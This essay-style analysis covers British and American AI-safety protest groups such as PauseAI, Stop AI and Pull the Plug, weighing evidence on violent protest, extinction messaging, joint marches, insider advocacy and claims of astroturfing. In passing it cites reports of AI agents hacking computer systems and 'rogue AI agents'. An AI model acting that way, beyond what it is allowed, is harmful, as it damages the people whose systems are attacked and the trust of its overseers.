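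The American civil rights era offers evidence that violent protest can drive voters away. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and speeches in Congress turned towards law and order. Wasow used rainfall, similarly to the Tea Party study, to estimate the effect of the violent protests of 1968. He found that they moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

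Wasow's results seem to contradict the experiments, in which even destructive tactics helped moderates. One likely reason is that the experiments described two separate groups to people who were paying attention. Voters who saw unrest on the news in 1968 may not have distinguished between the groups involved, so moderates would not have benefited from being compared with a more destructive group.

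PauseAI has reason to worry that people will confuse it with Stop AI. Few people know either group's name, the names are similar, and former PauseAI activists founded Stop AI. One reader of PauseAI's appeal argued that nobody could evaluate it without considering PauseAI US, although the two are separate organisations. If people who follow the field closely find these groups hard to separate, most voters are even less likely to tell them apart.

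Stop AI's blockades have probably had little effect so far on support for PauseAI in Britain, because most British people have never heard of the blockades. If someone with links to any of these groups carried out a deadly attack, there is perhaps an 80% chance that British politicians would become noticeably less willing to appear with PauseAI.

### Does it help to talk about extinction?

Critics say that warnings of extinction are speculative and serve AI companies' interests. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which had also criticised the Bletchley agenda. They object to a calculation that multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result outweighs any harm to people alive now, even though the chance is only somebody's opinion.

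They also argue that worrying about extinction doesn't threaten companies' profits, which are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible while avoiding questions about discrimination or manipulation.

This is a good argument against a company that warns of extinction and keeps building, but a weaker one against PauseAI, because a pause would cost the companies a great deal. Some people in the industry treat regulation as a threat. Leading the Future, a network of American political committees, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose others. Its backers included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

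PauseAI's argument doesn't depend on the calculation about future people either, because a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would be an emergency for people alive today. The critics' doubts about where such a figure comes from still apply, since nobody can check it against past cases.

#### Does it distract people from present harms?

The best evidence suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe do not distract people from AI's present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

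The experiments tested brief exposure to headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also measured worry among the public, whereas critics of the Bletchley summit were concerned about ministers' attention. Because the summit had only two days, extinction warnings may have taken official time from other harms even if they didn't reduce public concern about those harms.

#### Does it bring people in?

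PauseAI's British sign-ups surged in September 2026 after the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. "Suddenly the message clicks," Joseph Miller told Foot. This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't necessarily put people off.

But PauseAI had been giving the same warning for three years and had attracted far fewer people. This time the messengers had worked at Anthropic, and there were reports of AI agents hacking computer systems. Extinction warnings may work mainly when they come from someone who knows the technology and has something to lose by speaking, or when the news makes them easier to believe.

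A message about autonomous weapons might do better. Social Change Lab found that these weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, Transformer reported in early 2026. A machine that kills people is easier to picture than a system that escapes human control. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, spoke about such weapons at the February march. However, people who fear them might want a weapons treaty and have no opinion on training frontier models.

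These studies measured worry rather than action. PauseAI could learn more by sending different messages to randomly chosen groups on its mailing list and counting how many people from each group came to a meeting.

### Should PauseAI march with people who want something else?

The joint march of February 2026 brought together people with very different complaints. Pull the Plug, whose founders include Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, says it is not anti-AI. It wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions. Transformer reported that the marchers included picture-book illustrators who feared for their work and a musician who wanted the authorities to license only legitimate uses of AI. One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

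Lurken argued that campaigners could talk about present harms and unlikely disasters without setting one against the other. The climate movement is a precedent, and Rogers thinks it works because groups with different methods share one goal, to slow and reverse global heating. AI campaigners have no such goal yet, but she suggested they might find one if they met regularly.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm such an alliance. He gave data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides cannot agree on.

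In Wouters and Walgrave's results, a crowd about ten times as large raised politicians' intention to act by 0.44 points on a scale of 10, and a crowd united behind one demand raised it by 0.35 points compared with a divided crowd. If every tenfold increase has the same effect, doubling a crowd adds about 0.13 points (0.44 × log₁₀ 2). By this rough estimate, an alliance that doubled the crowd but divided its demands would lose more than it gained. The crowd would have to be about six times as large to make up for the division.

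Marching together probably does PauseAI and Pull the Plug less harm than the experiment suggests, because the divided crowd in the experiment made unrelated demands, whereas both groups want governments to control AI companies. A bigger march is also more likely to get into the news.

PauseAI worries that general hostility to AI will absorb its movement. It does not want to be seen as anti-technology, and it distrusts the angrier parts of the anti-AI scene. National chapters therefore use its name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. PauseAI also wants support from all the main political parties.

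PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched separately that autumn, two weeks apart. PauseAI's November march may have drawn fewer than the 1,000 people reported elsewhere. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put the turnout in the hundreds. In December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug had invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs.

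A Conservative MP would probably have taken the December march for a left-wing event. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), one of the few reports of it, appeared in *Socialist Worker*. PauseAI wants support across the parties, which would be a good reason to stay away, but neither group has publicly explained why they marched separately. Their messages still overlapped, as Mills saw placards in December that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

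### Do protesters cost insiders their influence?

Many people in AI safety prefer insider advocacy, which means working in companies, government or research groups and persuading decision makers in private. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, parts of the EU's AI Act and the British government's success in recruiting experts to AISI.

The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would put such work at risk, because reasonable organisations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters" and simplistic demands would crowd out workable ones. Others fear that AI safety would become a cause of one party, as climate policy has in the United States, and that its advisers would then be welcome only in some governments. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US shares this fear and wants to keep the campaign's message bipartisan.

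Supporters of protest reply that policies won by insiders do not last. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, compares even the best policy possible under present political conditions to a spider's web in front of a Boeing 747. A government risks little by dropping a policy if no voters will complain.

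Some insiders have also lost patience with the AI companies. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a LessWrong post, Raemon (2026) accepts that a safety-minded company could in principle use its position to win strong rules, but thinks Anthropic has used it to ask for weak ones. Raemon announced a plan to join a protest outside Anthropic's offices against its first sale of shares to the public. The post also says that employees who work hard on safety may feel that campaigners ignore the differences between companies.

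There is little evidence from Britain that protest reduces insiders' access to politicians. ControlAI won over more politicians while the marches were growing, and in November 2026 Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI's directors. British support for regulation also still crosses party lines. But this doesn't show that protest gave insiders more influence, since rogue AI agents and cyberattacks would have made ministers listen to experts anyway. There is perhaps a 5% chance that lawful protest has noticeably reduced insiders' access in Britain.

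The risk of polarisation may grow with the movement. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said its protests are often small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". To grow, the movement will have to recruit people unlike its founders, and these recruits may already have strong party loyalties. Pollsters could detect polarisation early by tracking whether Labour, Conservative and Reform voters move apart on AI.

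Miller's preferred model is the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined allies in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, and many people in PauseAI do not think they have that long.

### Are the protests manufactured?

Some American conservatives say that the alarm about AI is artificial. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) mocks a small march past OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper *Stanford Review*, alleges more specifically that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and used a network of donors, political committees, research groups and advocacy organisations to win public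 support.

The T-shirts prove very little, since movements of every kind have worn matching clothes to show unity.

The charge about donors has more merit. The Future of Life Institute helps to fund PauseAI and also lobbies governments itself, so the two are not fully independent sources for a politician who hears from both. Pull the Plug raises money from members, foundations and individuals, but its website does not name the foundations.

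PauseAI's budget is smaller than one would expect of a manufactured movement. Leading the Future started with more than 160 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years, and in mid-2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money that October. Donors have given far more to AI safety as a whole. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, but that money funded research, not protests.

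Money can raise a protest's turnout, but it does not make the marchers insincere, and no evidence has emerged that anyone paid people to attend. Researchers could test the charge of insincerity by asking a random sample of marchers how they heard about the protest, who paid for their journey and whether they had worried about AI before a campaign contacted them.
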